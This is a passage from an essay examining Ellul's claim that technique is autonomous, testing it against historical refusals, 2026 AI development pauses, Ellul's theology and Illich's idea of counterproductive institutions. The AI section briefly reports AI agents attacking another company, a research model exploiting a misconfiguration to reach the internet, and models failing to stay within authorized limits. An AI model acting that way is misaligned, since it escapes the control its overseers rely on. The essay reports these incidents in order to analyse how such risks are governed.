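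In 2018, after years of complaints along these lines, Facebook changed its ranking to favour "meaningful social interactions", which it estimated partly from comments and reshares. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2021 that the company's own researchers had warned that the change rewarded angry posts. The complaints did affect the ranking, but only after engineers had turned them into another set of counts. This is close to what Ellul described, although here a company had chosen the measure and could change it.

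In March 1973, four years before Ellul's book appeared, Olivier Guichard, the French minister responsible for housing, issued a circular to stop the building of more large estates. Ellul leaves this out of his housing example. Guichard gave social reasons, which are a clear case of qualitative information from outside. Ellul was therefore wrong that the process could not turn back, though he was right that it is slow, since the correction came about twenty years late and did nothing for people already living on the estates.

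Ellul's argument that the system forms people's judgment would also rule out his own criticism. He grew up in the same society as the planners and still noticed what was wrong with the housing, so a minister's upbringing need not prevent him from noticing it either. Ellul could make the weaker claim that people who see such problems seldom hold office, or that they take office too late to change what has been built. Both versions are plausible, but they require evidence about particular institutions.

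### Weaker versions of the claim

Winner takes his idea of autonomous technology directly from Ellul but uses it more cautiously. He applies the phrase to every report that technology has escaped human control, and he treats those reports as symptoms that need a diagnosis. He takes them to suggest that some old assumptions have failed: that people understand best what they have made, that they control it, and that it is a neutral means.

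Nobody now understands more than a small part of the technology they depend on. Specialists are no better off outside their own fields, and most people cannot repair what they own. People can therefore lose control of technology without anything else gaining it, which answers Ong's objection. Winner also separates apparatus from techniques, organizations and large networks, so that a critic can replace a complaint about "technology" with one about something that can be investigated, such as an electricity grid.

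He also gives a more ordinary explanation of how values adapt. In what he calls "reverse adaptation", people adjust their ends to fit the means they already have. A hospital that has bought an expensive scanner, for example, will tend to find more reasons to scan. This explanation is easier to believe than a new morality spreading through a whole civilization. The change it describes is also easier to reverse, because a hospital can change how it pays for scans.

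The philosopher David Roden keeps more of Ellul's theory. *In and Out of Control* divides the theory into an account of the essence of technique, which is efficiency, and of the conditions under which technique becomes autonomous. Roden argues that the two conflict. A technique can spread on its own only if people can copy it from one setting to another, and in the new setting it may do something quite different. Punched cards controlled the patterns in woven silk before clerks used them to count a census, and no single standard of efficiency covers both uses.

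Roden explains this copying with an idea from Jacques Derrida, who argued that a written sign must be repeatable in contexts its author never foresaw. Roden then rebuilds the theory without the essence, and so concludes that technique can escape control without prescribing any values. This is probably the most defensible form of the autonomy claim, but it abandons Ellul's main complaint, that technique pushes other values aside.

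Lovasz reads Ellul through the German sociologist Niklas Luhmann, who described modern society as a set of systems that each sort the world in their own terms. A court, for instance, judges whether something is legal or illegal, whatever else is at stake. Luhmann placed technology outside society, along with nature, but he noticed that the risks of advanced technology become known only in use, and that people then control them with more technology. Lovasz goes further, following André Reichel's proposal that technology is also such a system and sorts everything by whether it works or fails.

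On this account, autonomy means that a "selectively closed" system can determine itself. Outside concerns enter the system only after somebody translates them into technical terms. If the public fears that a bridge will collapse, for example, the engineer receives that fear as a figure for the load the bridge must carry. This explains why moral objections so often seem to have no effect on technicians, without assuming that technicians are immoral or that machines are alive.

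But a system can be closed in this way and still take direction from outside. Luhmann distinguished a system's code from the rules for applying it. A parliament can change the law, though it cannot make a court stop asking what is legal. It can also change what counts as a working machine. After the US Congress ordered steep cuts in car emissions in 1970, engineers could go on judging engines solely by whether they worked, but an engine too dirty to sell no longer counted as working.

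## Technologies refused, paused and accelerated as tests of autonomy

If technique is autonomous in the strongest sense, no society that knows a method is more efficient can keep refusing it for non-technical reasons. Ellul wrote that technique "does not tolerate being halted for a moral reason". He accepted that a government could stop it for a time, but predicted that politics "would inevitably lose out" and that such a decision would prove "ruinous for politics itself".

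A counterexample therefore needs people who know that a method works better by its users' standards, reject it for reasons other than cost or malfunction, and keep rejecting it without ruining themselves. Ellul never said how long a refusal has to last. Twenty-five years seems a fair minimum, because by then most of the people who first refused have passed the decision on to others.

A defender of Ellul can say of almost any case that the method wasn't better, that the objection was technical, or that the refusal will end eventually. The first two replies are sometimes right. The third is useless as a defence because no case could refute it.

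Ellul did commit himself on one example, space research. In October 1963 the Soviet space official Leonid Sedov declared that no force could stop it, and Ellul thought this "remarkable declaration" applied to all technology. The last Apollo crew left the Moon nine years later, after the US government had cut the programme's budget and dropped three planned landings. Space research continued with probes and stations, so Sedov was partly right. But nobody walked on the Moon again in the next fifty years, although the method was proven, because governments had other things to spend the money on.

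### Four cases of restraint

Ellul himself mentions the most famous pause in biology. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which is DNA combined from different organisms. They feared that bacteria carrying genes for antibiotic resistance or from a tumour virus might escape and infect people. As far as anyone knows, biologists complied. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work with precautions matched to the risk, such as sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them. The US National Institutes of Health issued similar guidelines in 1976 and soon began to relax them. By 1982 American regulators had approved insulin made by engineered bacteria.

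Ellul cites Berg's group as scientists who saw the consequences of their work and demanded a halt. Later in the same chapter he says that researchers refuse to ask whether their research is good or bad, which is hard to reconcile with this example. Still, the case does little to weaken his theory. The organizers worried about infection, and they kept human genetic engineering and biological weapons off the agenda. The general pause ended after about seven months, almost entirely because containment, a form of safety engineering, addressed the risk of infection.

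The US Congress went further with the supersonic airliner. Boeing was building two prototypes at public expense when the Senate voted 51 to 46 on 24 March 1971 to stop funding them. Opponents objected to sonic booms, noise around airports and possible damage to the upper atmosphere. Many economists added that if the aircraft could make money, private investors would have paid for it. In 1973 the Federal Aviation Administration banned civil supersonic flight over land.

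Ellul could reply that the supersonic airliner was the less efficient machine. Concorde, its Anglo-French rival, saved hours but burned several times as much fuel per passenger as a Boeing 747, and only two airlines flew it, from 1976 to 2003. This reply works well for the Senate's vote but less well for the ban on overland supersonic flight, which closed many of the most promising routes to faster aircraft because people on the ground hated the noise. The ban stood for over fifty years, until President Trump ordered its repeal in June 2025. By then, designers were claiming they could keep the boom from reaching the ground.

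The aftermath also contradicts Ellul's forecast of ruin. The United States kept its aircraft industry, while Britain and France wrote off most of their development spending.

Heritable genome editing changes an embryo's DNA in a way that its descendants would inherit. A European convention prohibited it on ethical grounds in 1997, fifteen years before the editing tool CRISPR made it practical. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the embryos of twin girls. Other scientists condemned him, and a Chinese court sent him to prison for three years. In 2020 the bioethicist Françoise Baylis and colleagues found that 75 of the 96 countries with a relevant policy prohibited starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo.

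It is too early to call this a lasting refusal. Embryo editing is still unsafe, and most couples at risk of passing on a disease can screen their embryos instead, so governments have not yet had to refuse a technology that clearly works better than the alternative. Some investors expect governments to relax the rules. In 2025 the American start-up Preventive raised about $30 million for research on embryo editing.

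The case already counts against Ellul's monism, though, the claim that nobody can keep the good techniques and discard the bad. In 2023, British regulators approved a CRISPR treatment for sickle cell disease that alters a patient's blood cells but doesn't affect the patient's children. Using the same tool to make heritable changes is a crime, and so far that distinction has held.

The Amish, a Christian group of about 400,000 people in North America, provide the clearest counterexample. Each local congregation decides which technologies its members may use, based mainly on how they would affect the community. Around 1910, leaders in Lancaster County, Pennsylvania, barred telephones from the home, where a call could replace a visit. They later let neighbours share one in a shed. In the 1920s they barred tractors from the fields, though the Amish there recognise that a tractor ploughs faster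 than horses. Farmers may still use a tractor engine to run machinery at the barn. The ban on tractors in the fields has lasted a century, while the Amish population has doubled about every twenty years.

The Amish live at the edge of the technical system and depend on it, as Ellul would probably point out. They sell to its customers and use its hospitals, and a 1972 Supreme Court ruling lets them take their children out of school at fourteen. High land prices have pushed many of the men out of farming and into workshops, where they power their tools with compressed air. These facts show that refusal is difficult and needs tolerant neighbours, but not that it is impossible. Yet the Amish agree with Ellul that techniques arrive linked together, which is why they examine each one closely before accepting it.

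Refusal lasted where the people refusing controlled the money or the law, or could fall behind and still get by. Congress could cancel an airliner because it was funding the project. An Amish farm can survive beside a more productive one because its owners don't need to match their neighbour's harvest to stay on the land.

### The AI pauses of 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI, which build some of the most capable AI models, are in neither position. Anthropic had promised to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, but in February 2026 it dropped that promise for cases where it has no significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Ellul's premise about rivalry predicts this kind of retreat.

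In July, 1,171 employees of AI companies signed a statement called *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that capabilities might soon outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the systems, and that each company and country was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools that would make a slowdown possible, but did not ask for a slowdown itself.

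OpenAI nevertheless paused some of its training twice. After its AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, it paused part of its training for two weeks in August and delayed its largest planned run until 28 August, according to its own account in *Path to Astra* (2026). In September it paused training of its most capable models after a research model exploited a configuration error to reach the internet. Training resumed on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Reuters also reported in September that OpenAI had shelved the October release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not reliably stay within its authorized limits in tests.

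These pauses resemble Asilomar, except that they were shorter. Each followed an accident or a bad test result, and work could resume once the problem was repaired. In September, OpenAI checked its repairs by having teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and the agents found previously unknown flaws. This is very close to Ellul's claim that people solve the problems of technique with more technique.

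By then the companies' leaders were asking for a slower pace in general. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Dario Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, argued that work on preventing risks needed time to catch up with capabilities. Within nine hours, the four biggest AI companies had endorsed a slower pace, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). President Trump did not endorse one, and the Associated Press reported on 29 September that he had vowed never to "stifle" AI.

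On 30 November that year, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pre-training of its next model, the long first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities, from November until at least January. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that Amodei stressed that no security incident had prompted the decision. The delay is a better test of autonomy than OpenAI's pauses because Anthropic acted before anything had gone wrong.

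The delay is still a weak test of autonomy. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) notes that smaller-scale research continued during the delay, and that Anthropic used the time to move dozens of engineers from capabilities to safety and related work. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, points out that nobody outside the company saw the original schedule, so no outsider can confirm that it changed. The post also found the delay in the prospectus that Anthropic had filed in October before selling shares. The prospectus said the delay was to protect the model's weights from theft. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and they are a large part of what the company owns. The blogger does believe the schedule changed, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

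Companies may also have a financial motive for slowing down. The Chinese version of the UA.News article cites Semafor editor Reed Albergotti, who thinks a slowdown suits them because each new model costs so much more than the last. *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing* (Rao, 2026) defends pacing with the slogan "smooth AI is fast AI". If companies are slowing down for such reasons, the slowdown doesn't count against Ellul's thesis, because they are choosing restraint as the more efficient method.

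### A limit that better engineering would not remove

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, also published on 30 November, does not fit this pattern. In it, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Their reason, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), is that even a perfectly aligned system, one that does just what its makers intend, could escape human control. OpenAI said it would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that surrenders that control.

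This objection would apply even to a perfectly aligned system, which has no defect for engineers to repair. A company that kept to such a limit when it could build a better model would be making the refusal that Ellul thought impossible.

This is still only a proposal, and its details weaken it. Altman wants the limits to rise as confidence in safety grows and human capabilities expand. OpenAI suggests setting them using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests. Engineers would then treat a concern about who controls the future as a numerical limit, much as they treat the public's fear of a bridge collapse as a load requirement. UA.News also reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that laboratories calculate perplexity differently, which makes their figures hard to compare.

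### Whether rivalry can work the other way

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still calls stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". One of his reasons is that authoritarian states must not build it first, which reflects the rivalry between nations that Ellul described. He also thinks the benefits are great and that people can build AI safely, and he says Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed this.

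But he denies that competition always favours the less careful company. In what he calls a "Race to the Top", rivals copy good practices because recruits and customers reward them. He asks new hires at Anthropic to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice attracted them, and says those companies then become much more interested in it.

This is a gap in Ellul's argument. Competitors copy whatever wins, and what wins depends on what other people are willing to reward. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts that the effect is strong enough, because Anthropic has to stay near the front to lead by example, so its rivals feel pushed to be faster as well as safer. He also suspects that some job candidates name a practice mainly to show that they would fit in, which would mislead other companies about what matters to recruits.

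As well as setting an example, Amodei wants Congress to bind every frontier AI company and let regulators block the training or release of models that pass a capability threshold without matching gains in safety. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that he names no thresholds and presents Anthropic's own measures as experiments, not permanent commitments. A private agreement between the companies might break competition law, and UA.News reports that OpenAI had asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be legal. The companies therefore cannot easily escape their rivalry without government action, and in September the US president had promised not to hold them back.

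### AI that helps to build AI

Ellul's claim that technique grows by self-augmentation now has an unusually direct test, because AI companies use their models to develop the next ones. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude "led" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. The figure needs some caution because Anthropic's own models produced the ratings behind it. The company also found no sustained doubling in the pace of its progress.

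The two findings are compatible. If Claude did its 26 per cent of the work instantly and people took as long as before over the rest, the whole would take 74 per cent of the old time, so progress would be about 1.35 times as fast. To double the pace this way, Claude would have to do half the work instantly. The estimate is crude, since supervision takes time and Claude also helps with tasks that people lead, but it shows how Claude can do a large share of the work while progress speeds up only modestly.

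Ellul's second law is that technical progress tends to be geometric. Whether that holds for AI depends on how much a better model speeds up research and how much harder the next improvement is to find. Suppose each doubling of a model's ability doubles the speed of research. If each doubling takes one and a half times as much research as the last, a doubling that took eight months will be followed by one that takes six, and then by one that takes four and a half. If it takes three times as much, the eight months become twelve and then eighteen. AI is improving AI in both cases, but progress slows down in the second. The rise from 1 to 26 per cent therefore supports Ellul's description of techniques that help to produce their successors, but does not establish his law.

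Ellul also thought that no one directed self-augmentation, because it came from small improvements by thousands of people. This describes frontier AI poorly, because a new model depends on an enormous training run that a few executives can postpone. Anthropic has said it will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to make future models more capable. Amodei wants a law that initially sets the wait at 60 to 90 days, and he compares such waits to the control rods that slow a nuclear reactor.

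If a company trained a frontier model every four months and could do nothing useful without the newest one, a 14-day wait would lengthen the cycle by about 12 per cent, and a wait of 60 to 90 days by 50 to 75 per cent. The real effect would be smaller, because researchers could keep using the previous model. Still, a waiting period acts on the source of the acceleration. Ellul called this feedback, and thought the technical system lacked it.

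### Which reading of autonomy survives

Outside judgment can redirect technique for long periods, so the strongest reading of the autonomy thesis is false. Amish congregations have refused the tractor for a century, and the ban on supersonic flight over land lasted two generations, and neither restriction ruined the people who imposed it.

The reading that people choose methods by technical standards, whatever else they believe, does better, but it holds only where rivals compete on a shared measure, falling behind threatens their survival, and nobody has authority over all of them. AI companies met all three conditions in 2026. Their leaders said publicly that the pace was dangerous, and more than a thousand of their employees warned that it might become so. Even so, the pauses whose length is known lasted only weeks, and the companies justified them almost entirely by the need for better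 safeguards.

On this weaker reading, the outcome should change if the conditions do. A law that bound every American developer would remove part of the rivalry, though it would not bind Chinese companies. The real test would come when a company had met every safety requirement and still wanted to build something more capable than the law allowed. If the limit held, for reasons like those Altman and Brockman give, even the weaker reading would no longer describe AI.

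## Ellul's theology and the faith behind the critiques

Ellul was a lay theologian in the French Reformed Church as well as a sociologist. In his religious books he argued that people can judge technique as a whole only from outside it, which for him meant from faith in God. He did not expect legislatures or company directors to supply the outside judgment that technique lacks. *The Technological Society* gives little hint of this reliance on faith, so many readers have known only half of his argument.

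### Why he wrote two sets of books

Ellul discovered Marx in 1930, around the time his father lost his job, and felt that he at last understood why his family was poor. But Marx could not help him with death or love, and in 1932 he suddenly converted to Christianity. In *Perspectives on Our Age*, a 1979 book of interviews, he recalls refusing to give up either Marx or Christianity. He could not assign society to Marx and the soul to the Bible, because each was meant to cover the whole of life.

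Ellul called his solution dialectic, a way of thinking that keeps two opposed claims and expects history, or a person's life, to work out the conflict. His example was St Paul, who tells Christians both that God has already saved them and that they must work for their salvation. Ellul thought a person could live by both claims, even though they conflict in theory, because someone who is sure of being saved is free to do the work.

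He planned his books in the same way. In 1970 he wrote that each of his sociological studies had a biblical or theological one that "answered" it, by which he meant that it stated the opposite pole, not that it solved the problem. The New Atlantis lists *The Meaning of the City* and *The Ethics of Freedom* among the counterparts of *The Technological Society*.

Keeping Ellul's theological books separate from his sociological ones protected both. He disliked theologians who trimmed Christianity to suit the times, and he wanted Christians to study society as it was. But in 1981 he complained that nobody was reading the two sets of books together. He was partly to blame, since he had not told readers of *The Technological Society* that it had a theological counterpart.

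### Cain's city and the sacred dam

The plan for both sets goes back to four talks that Ellul gave to a Christian audience in 1946. They became *Presence in the Modern World* (1948), which an earlier translator called *The Presence of the Kingdom*. Ellul already listed "the autonomous rise of technique" among the structures that every political party accepted. He thought even revolutionaries would strengthen these structures, because they would need propaganda to win a mass following, and propaganda would destroy what freedom people had left.

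The book attributes this to the Fall, the Christian doctrine that human beings broke with God and the break damaged everything they do. Ellul wrote that the fallen world has a "will to suicide" and cannot save itself. He believed Christians should find the point where the world is currently destroying itself and resist there, rather than try to build God's kingdom on earth. He was appalled when a Catholic magazine suggested that the washing machine might be a means of France's salvation.

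In *Theology of Technique*, Rognon (2024) explains that Ellul placed technique in the order of necessity, where people cannot choose, and Christian ethics in the order of freedom. In his late book *The Technological Bluff*, Ellul said the "bluff" was to call technical progress a growth in freedom even though people were giving up freedoms for power and efficiency.

*The Meaning of the City* tells the same story through the Bible. After Cain murders his brother, God condemns him to wander but marks him so that nobody will take revenge. Instead of relying on this gift, Cain turns to a human means of protection and builds the first city. *Encyclopedia Babylonica* (2023) summarizes Ellul's reading that Cain builds the walls to refuse God's protection and insist on independence. Ellul extends the charge to every city since, including Venice and New York, in a passage reproduced in Patheos' *Quote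 of the Week*.

God then chooses Jerusalem as "a foothold in man's world", a phrase that Barkley (2014) quotes. But a reviewer in Patheos (*The Meaning of the City*, 2019) objects that Ellul still treats the city as wholly a curse, since God alone builds the New Jerusalem at the end of time. Ellul did point out that the Bible begins in a garden and ends in a city, which suggests that God accepts the form people chose. Still, the charge that the city is a substitute for something better depends on theology, because a reader who does not believe that God offered Cain protection would see the walls as just a sensible precaution.

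Ellul's claim about the sacred depends much less on his faith. He thought that people who lose one religion soon find another, and that many had come to revere technique. In a passage from *The Technological Society* that he repeats in *Perspectives on Our Age*, he says people cannot accept that a great dam produces only electricity. Building it demanded such sacrifices that they look for a higher meaning in it.

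Willem Vanderburg, the engineer who interviewed Ellul, concludes in his preface to the second edition that people who can imagine nothing more valuable than technique will find it hard to regulate and will treat its critics as heretics. An atheist could accept this and look for evidence, for instance in whether officials answer a critic's figures or merely call her an enemy of progress. But Ellul also counted drugs, horoscopes and popular music as religious. If the term covers all of these, calling technique sacred explains little about why it is so hard to restrain.

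### Non-power

The closest Ellul came to a remedy was an ethic of non-power, under which "man will agree not to do all he is capable of". Non-power differs from weakness because it means choosing not to use a power one has. Ellul's model was Jesus, who said at his arrest that he could summon legions of angels, but did not summon them. A town council practises something like non-power if it can afford a camera on every corner but chooses not to install them so that people can walk about unwatched.

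This is a direct answer to automatism, since declining the most efficient method is a choice. But Ellul never made clear how the ethic would take hold, and an obvious difficulty is that a rival may develop the power one side gives up. In 1969 President Nixon renounced biological weapons for the United States, which had a working programme. Three years later the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning them, and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. Nixon's decision still shows that a secular government can give up a power it has, though it helped that his advisers thought the weapons had little military use.

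Ellul could accept this risk more easily than most people. Gervais (2012), in *Temporalité et transcendance dans la pensée de Jacques Ellul*, explains that Ellul placed the origin and end of history in God and so relieved people of final responsibility for how it turns out. A Christian who believes this can do the right thing and accept losing. A person who thinks only human beings will determine the outcome has to ask whether others will show the same restraint, and if she wants inspections to make sure they do, she is relying on technique again.

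### The charge of fatalism

Reviewers of *The Technological Society* complained that Ellul had left people no way out. One wrote in 1971 of the "underlying absurdity" of his insistence that there was no hope of escape. *Technique and Control* quotes the historian Rupert Hall, who called Ellul a "prophet of disaster", and John Coleman, who thought he had forgotten that people can withdraw their consent, as they do in revolutions.

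Ellul had tried to forestall the charge in his foreword to the American edition. He said that his determinism applied to societies and not to persons. An insurer can likewise forecast next year's road deaths fairly accurately without denying that each driver is free to slow down. He also said that things would go as he described unless people pulled themselves together or something unforeseen intervened. Lastly, he defined freedom as overcoming a constraint, which makes describing the constraint the first step towards being free.

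A reader can accept all of this without believing in God, but it weakens the theory, because technique is not autonomous in the strongest sense if it prevails only while people fail to assert themselves. According to The New Atlantis, the book's worst fault may be that readers often cannot tell whether Ellul is describing society or exaggerating a tendency in it.

The distinction between societies and persons causes a further difficulty. Ellul urged people to resist technique in their work and families, yet he also wrote that an individual's acts "do not here and now exert any influence" on social mechanisms. He tried to reconcile these views through small local groups. He hoped for "mutants", people who could use techniques without being subordinate to them, and thought slow work with a few of them could begin to change society from within.

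Ellul's own record, which he reports candidly, gives this hope modest support. He left politics in 1947, disappointed, and then tried for fifteen years to reform his church without success. His two decades of work with young offenders did persuade many people that society might be at fault as well as the young, but by 1979 the French government was turning against that approach.

Ellul turns to theology to explain where hope comes from. In his 1981 essay "On Dialectic" he argued that if a system takes in every human activity, whatever opposes it must come from outside, and that only God revealed to human beings is outside it. *Perspectives on Our Age* compares this to a train, whose speed a passenger cannot judge without looking at a fixed point beyond it. Ellul rejected human nature, history and Marxism as fixed points because human nature varies too much, people can interpret history as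 they like, and the technical system had absorbed Marxism.

The comparison proves less than he wanted. A passenger can measure the train's speed against the platform or another train, without a point at absolute rest. In the same way, people can judge one part of life by standards they learned in another. For example, a nurse who has sat with her own dying father can use that experience to judge a hospital's timetable.

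Ellul would suspect that technique had shaped her standards too. Yet he also describes doctors he worked with in Aquitaine who concluded that many advanced laboratory tests gave them no more information than simpler methods that required greater personal commitment from the physician. By his account, they reached this conclusion as doctors, and he mentions no religious premise.

The argument from a total system fails for a similar reason. Dislike of noise was enough to keep supersonic airliners from flying over land, so the system had not absorbed every ordinary motive for refusing a technique. But the Amish, who have kept up the longest refusal, are a religious community, which is some evidence for Ellul. Faith may well help people bear the hardship of a refusal over generations, even if they do not need it to see what is wrong. A reader without faith can still reject fatalism, but her hope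 depends on what people do, and she has no assurance that they will do enough.

### Charity, grace and shared stories

Illich also came to explain modern institutions through Christianity, though he thought they had developed from it. He made this argument in conversations with the Canadian broadcaster David Cayley, published after Illich's death as *The Rivers North of the Future* (2005). He began with the parable of the Good Samaritan, who helps a wounded man from a hostile people. No rule of kinship or custom required the Samaritan to help, and Illich thought the parable had given people a new freedom to choose whom to treat as a neighbour.

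The Church then tried to use organization to guarantee what had been a free response. According to Illich, early Christian households kept a spare mattress, a candle and some bread in case Christ came to the door as a stranger. In the fourth century, bishops began to open hostels for strangers, and John Chrysostom warned that Christians would lose the habit of taking people in. Illich traced modern schools, hospitals and welfare agencies to this change, in which the neighbour became a client, and summed it up with the Latin proverb that the corruption of the best is the worst.

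Illich's thesis is hard to test as history. Chrysostom also built hospitals, so he evidently thought the two kinds of care could coexist. The Indian emperor Ashoka arranged medical care for people and animals in the third century BC, which shows that organized care does not need a Christian origin. Illich's claim is more plausible if it concerns only the modern expectation that institutions should provide care for everyone.

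Borgmann, a Catholic, argued in *Power Failure* (2003) that Christianity is the most promising response to a culture of technology and consumption. In Christian teaching, grace is a gift that nobody can earn or order, unlike the commodities that a device supplies on demand. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he compared the sacred in his religious writing with the things at the centre of focal practices, which also command respect and give people a sense of gratitude and place.

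He went on to argue that governments should fund and endorse religious celebrations. He thought public festivity was too fragile to leave to private associations, and that religion was the deepest orientation Americans shared, since most of them professed one. This argument rests on how many Americans are religious rather than on revelation, and it has weakened. Pew Research Center surveys found that the share of American adults with no religion rose from 16 per cent in 2007 to 29 per cent in 2023–24. A jazz festival, which Borgmann also wanted the public to support, can bring people together without asking taxpayers to endorse a religion they don't share.

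Postman asked for less in *The End of Education* (1995), where he argued that schools need shared stories that give people a reason to learn. He called these stories "gods" with a small g. His candidates included the Earth as a spaceship whose crew must look after it and the United States as an ongoing experiment. He judged such stories mainly by whether they gave people purpose and continuity, so a Christian and an atheist could share them.

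Ellul would have called this religion rather than faith. He thought religions are human products with a social function, such as holding a group together, and contrasted them with what God reveals. This distinction shows a weakness in Postman's proposal, because if officials choose a story to keep schools going, they are using it as a technique. Postman's best defence is that people can tell a story because they think it is true, as the one about the Earth largely is, and still benefit from it.

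### Which premises need theology

Ellul needs theology to claim that the fallen world cannot save itself and that only revelation provides a standpoint for judging technique as a whole. His claims about rivalry, how methods depend on one another, and people's reverence for technique are empirical. Non-power is an ethical principle, and fear of what people do with unlimited power is reason enough to adopt it. Faith adds a reason to keep to it when others do not.

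Illich's belief that the Samaritan responds to God in the wounded man is theological, and so is his judgment that organizing such help corrupts it. Whether organized services make people less willing to help one another is an empirical question. The claim that freely given help has a value that a paid service lacks is ethical, and many unbelievers share it.

Grace in Borgmann's full sense requires a giver, but much of his case against devices depends only on a gratitude anyone can feel, such as for an evening that went well in a way nobody planned. None of Postman's premises depends on theology. His claim that a society without shared stories loses its sense of purpose is empirical, and he did little to test it.

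The idea of a given human end, a way of living that is good for people whatever they want, is harder to classify. Christians base it on creation, but Aristotle argued for it from human nature, without appealing to revelation. The critics need something like it whenever they say that contented people are missing something. Without it, they cannot answer the family that has tried both kinds of dinner, knows what it is giving up, and still prefers the quick one.

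## Illich on counterproductive institutions and radical monopoly

Illich judged modern institutions by their own stated purposes. He argued that beyond a certain size, schools make people less able to learn, hospitals make them less healthy, and cars make them slower. If he is right, even someone who cares only about speed has a reason to limit cars. This makes his criticism harder to dismiss than an objection to quick dinners, which a family can answer by saying that it prefers them and that its evenings are its own business.

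Illich's "tools" include schools and hospitals as well as machines, so one argument can cover them all. In *Tools for Conviviality*, he even counts marriage laws. The word is nearly as broad as Ellul's "technique", but Illich thought people could keep some tools and give up others.

### The two watersheds

Illich took his main example from medicine. Around 1913, he wrote, a patient with a standard disease began to have a better than even chance of getting an effective treatment from a medical graduate. Quinine controlled malaria, and diabetics could soon treat themselves with insulin. Illich called this the first watershed, the point at which people apply new knowledge to a clear problem and can measure the improvement. He gave doctors only part of the credit because he thought the large fall in deaths came mostly from better sanitation, farming and habits.

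Illich dated the second watershed to the mid-1950s, when medicine had begun to create new kinds of disease. Antibiotics can do this by killing vulnerable bacteria and leaving resistant ones to multiply. The more widely doctors prescribe a drug, the more infections they see that it cannot cure. They then need a new drug, and the process starts again. Illich also thought that hospitals had created demand by excluding relatives from the care of the sick and dying, which left families dependent on professionals.

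In Illich's account, medicine approached the second watershed when each further step in professionalization did less for most people's health, and passed it when further steps harmed them. Shrinking benefits are very different from harm, since a town's tenth clinic may do less good than its first and still be worth building.

### Counterproductivity

Illich named this reversal counterproductivity in *Medical Nemesis*, his mid-1970s book on medicine. An institution is counterproductive when its use takes away from society the very thing it was meant to provide. He distinguished this from the more familiar problems of declining marginal utility, where each extra dollar buys less than the last, and negative externalities, where the harm falls on someone else, as with the fumes a driver leaves behind. A fuel tax could make drivers pay for their fumes, but it could not remove the counterproductivity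 of traffic, which is a loss of mobility itself.

Illich's account of counterproductivity depends on his claim that people meet most needs either by buying things or by doing things for themselves. Suppose the people of a town learn 60 units of useful knowledge on their own and 20 at school, a total of 80. If a larger school teaches them 40 units and leaves them time to learn only 50 on their own, the total rises to 90. If a still larger school teaches 50 and cuts their own learning to 25, the total falls to 75. The loss goes unnoticed because the school's output has risen each time and nobody counts what people learn on their own.

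The idea is coherent but hard to test because nobody records the missing quantity. Illich accepted that technical measurements could not settle the question and said that only political judgment could.

### The car arithmetic

Illich's best-known attempt to put numbers on the idea concerns cars. In *Energy and Equity*, he wrote that the model American man devoted more than 1,600 hours a year to his car to travel 7,500 miles (Illich, 1973), an average of about 4.7 miles an hour, slightly faster than walking.

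The total includes the hours the man spends driving, sitting in traffic and looking for parking, and the hours he works to pay for the car, fuel, tolls, insurance, taxes and fines. Illich left out time spent in hospitals, traffic courts and garages, or watching car advertisements. He gave no source alongside the figure and did not say how much of it was driving and how much earning. He also put the time at four waking hours a day, which makes 1,460 hours a year and raises the speed to just over five miles an hour.

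A rough recalculation gives a much higher speed. Suppose the man averages 25 miles an hour and spends 50 hours a year parking. Driving and parking then take 350 hours. In the early 1970s, the US government estimated the full cost of a standard car at about 14 cents a mile, or $1,050 for his 7,500 miles. The average worker earned roughly $4 an hour, and the federal minimum wage was $1.60.

| Hours counted | Hours a year | Miles per hour |
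|---|---|---|
| Illich's total | 1,600 | 4.7 |
| Driving and parking only | 350 | 21 |
| Driving, parking and earning $1,050 at $4 an hour | about 610 | 12 |
| The same at $1.60 an hour | about 1,010 | 7.5 |

Illich's total is therefore more than double what an average worker would have needed on these assumptions. Income tax or a more expensive car would narrow the gap but probably not close it. The recount still supports his argument about equality, because the same car is effectively much slower for a badly paid worker than for a well-paid one.

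Someone could also object to counting working time at all, because if the man would have worked the same hours without a car, owning one takes money he could have spent on other things, not his time. Errands, on the other hand, can lower the car's effective speed. When a supermarket three miles away replaces the corner shop, each trip adds six miles to the household's travel but gets it only what it had before. If a third of the average worker's miles were of this kind, he would travel 5,000 useful miles in his 610 hours, or about 8 miles an hour.

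Illich also claimed that societies with faster vehicles spend more of their time on travel. In the 1970s, the transport researcher Yacov Zahavi found that people in very different cities travelled for a little over an hour a day on average. That is about 7 per cent of waking hours, within the 3 to 8 per cent that Illich gave for countries with no transport industry. Zahavi's finding suggests that people use faster vehicles to go further rather than to save time. This fits Illich's remark that cars create distance, but does not show that travel itself takes up more of the day.

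### What makes a monopoly radical

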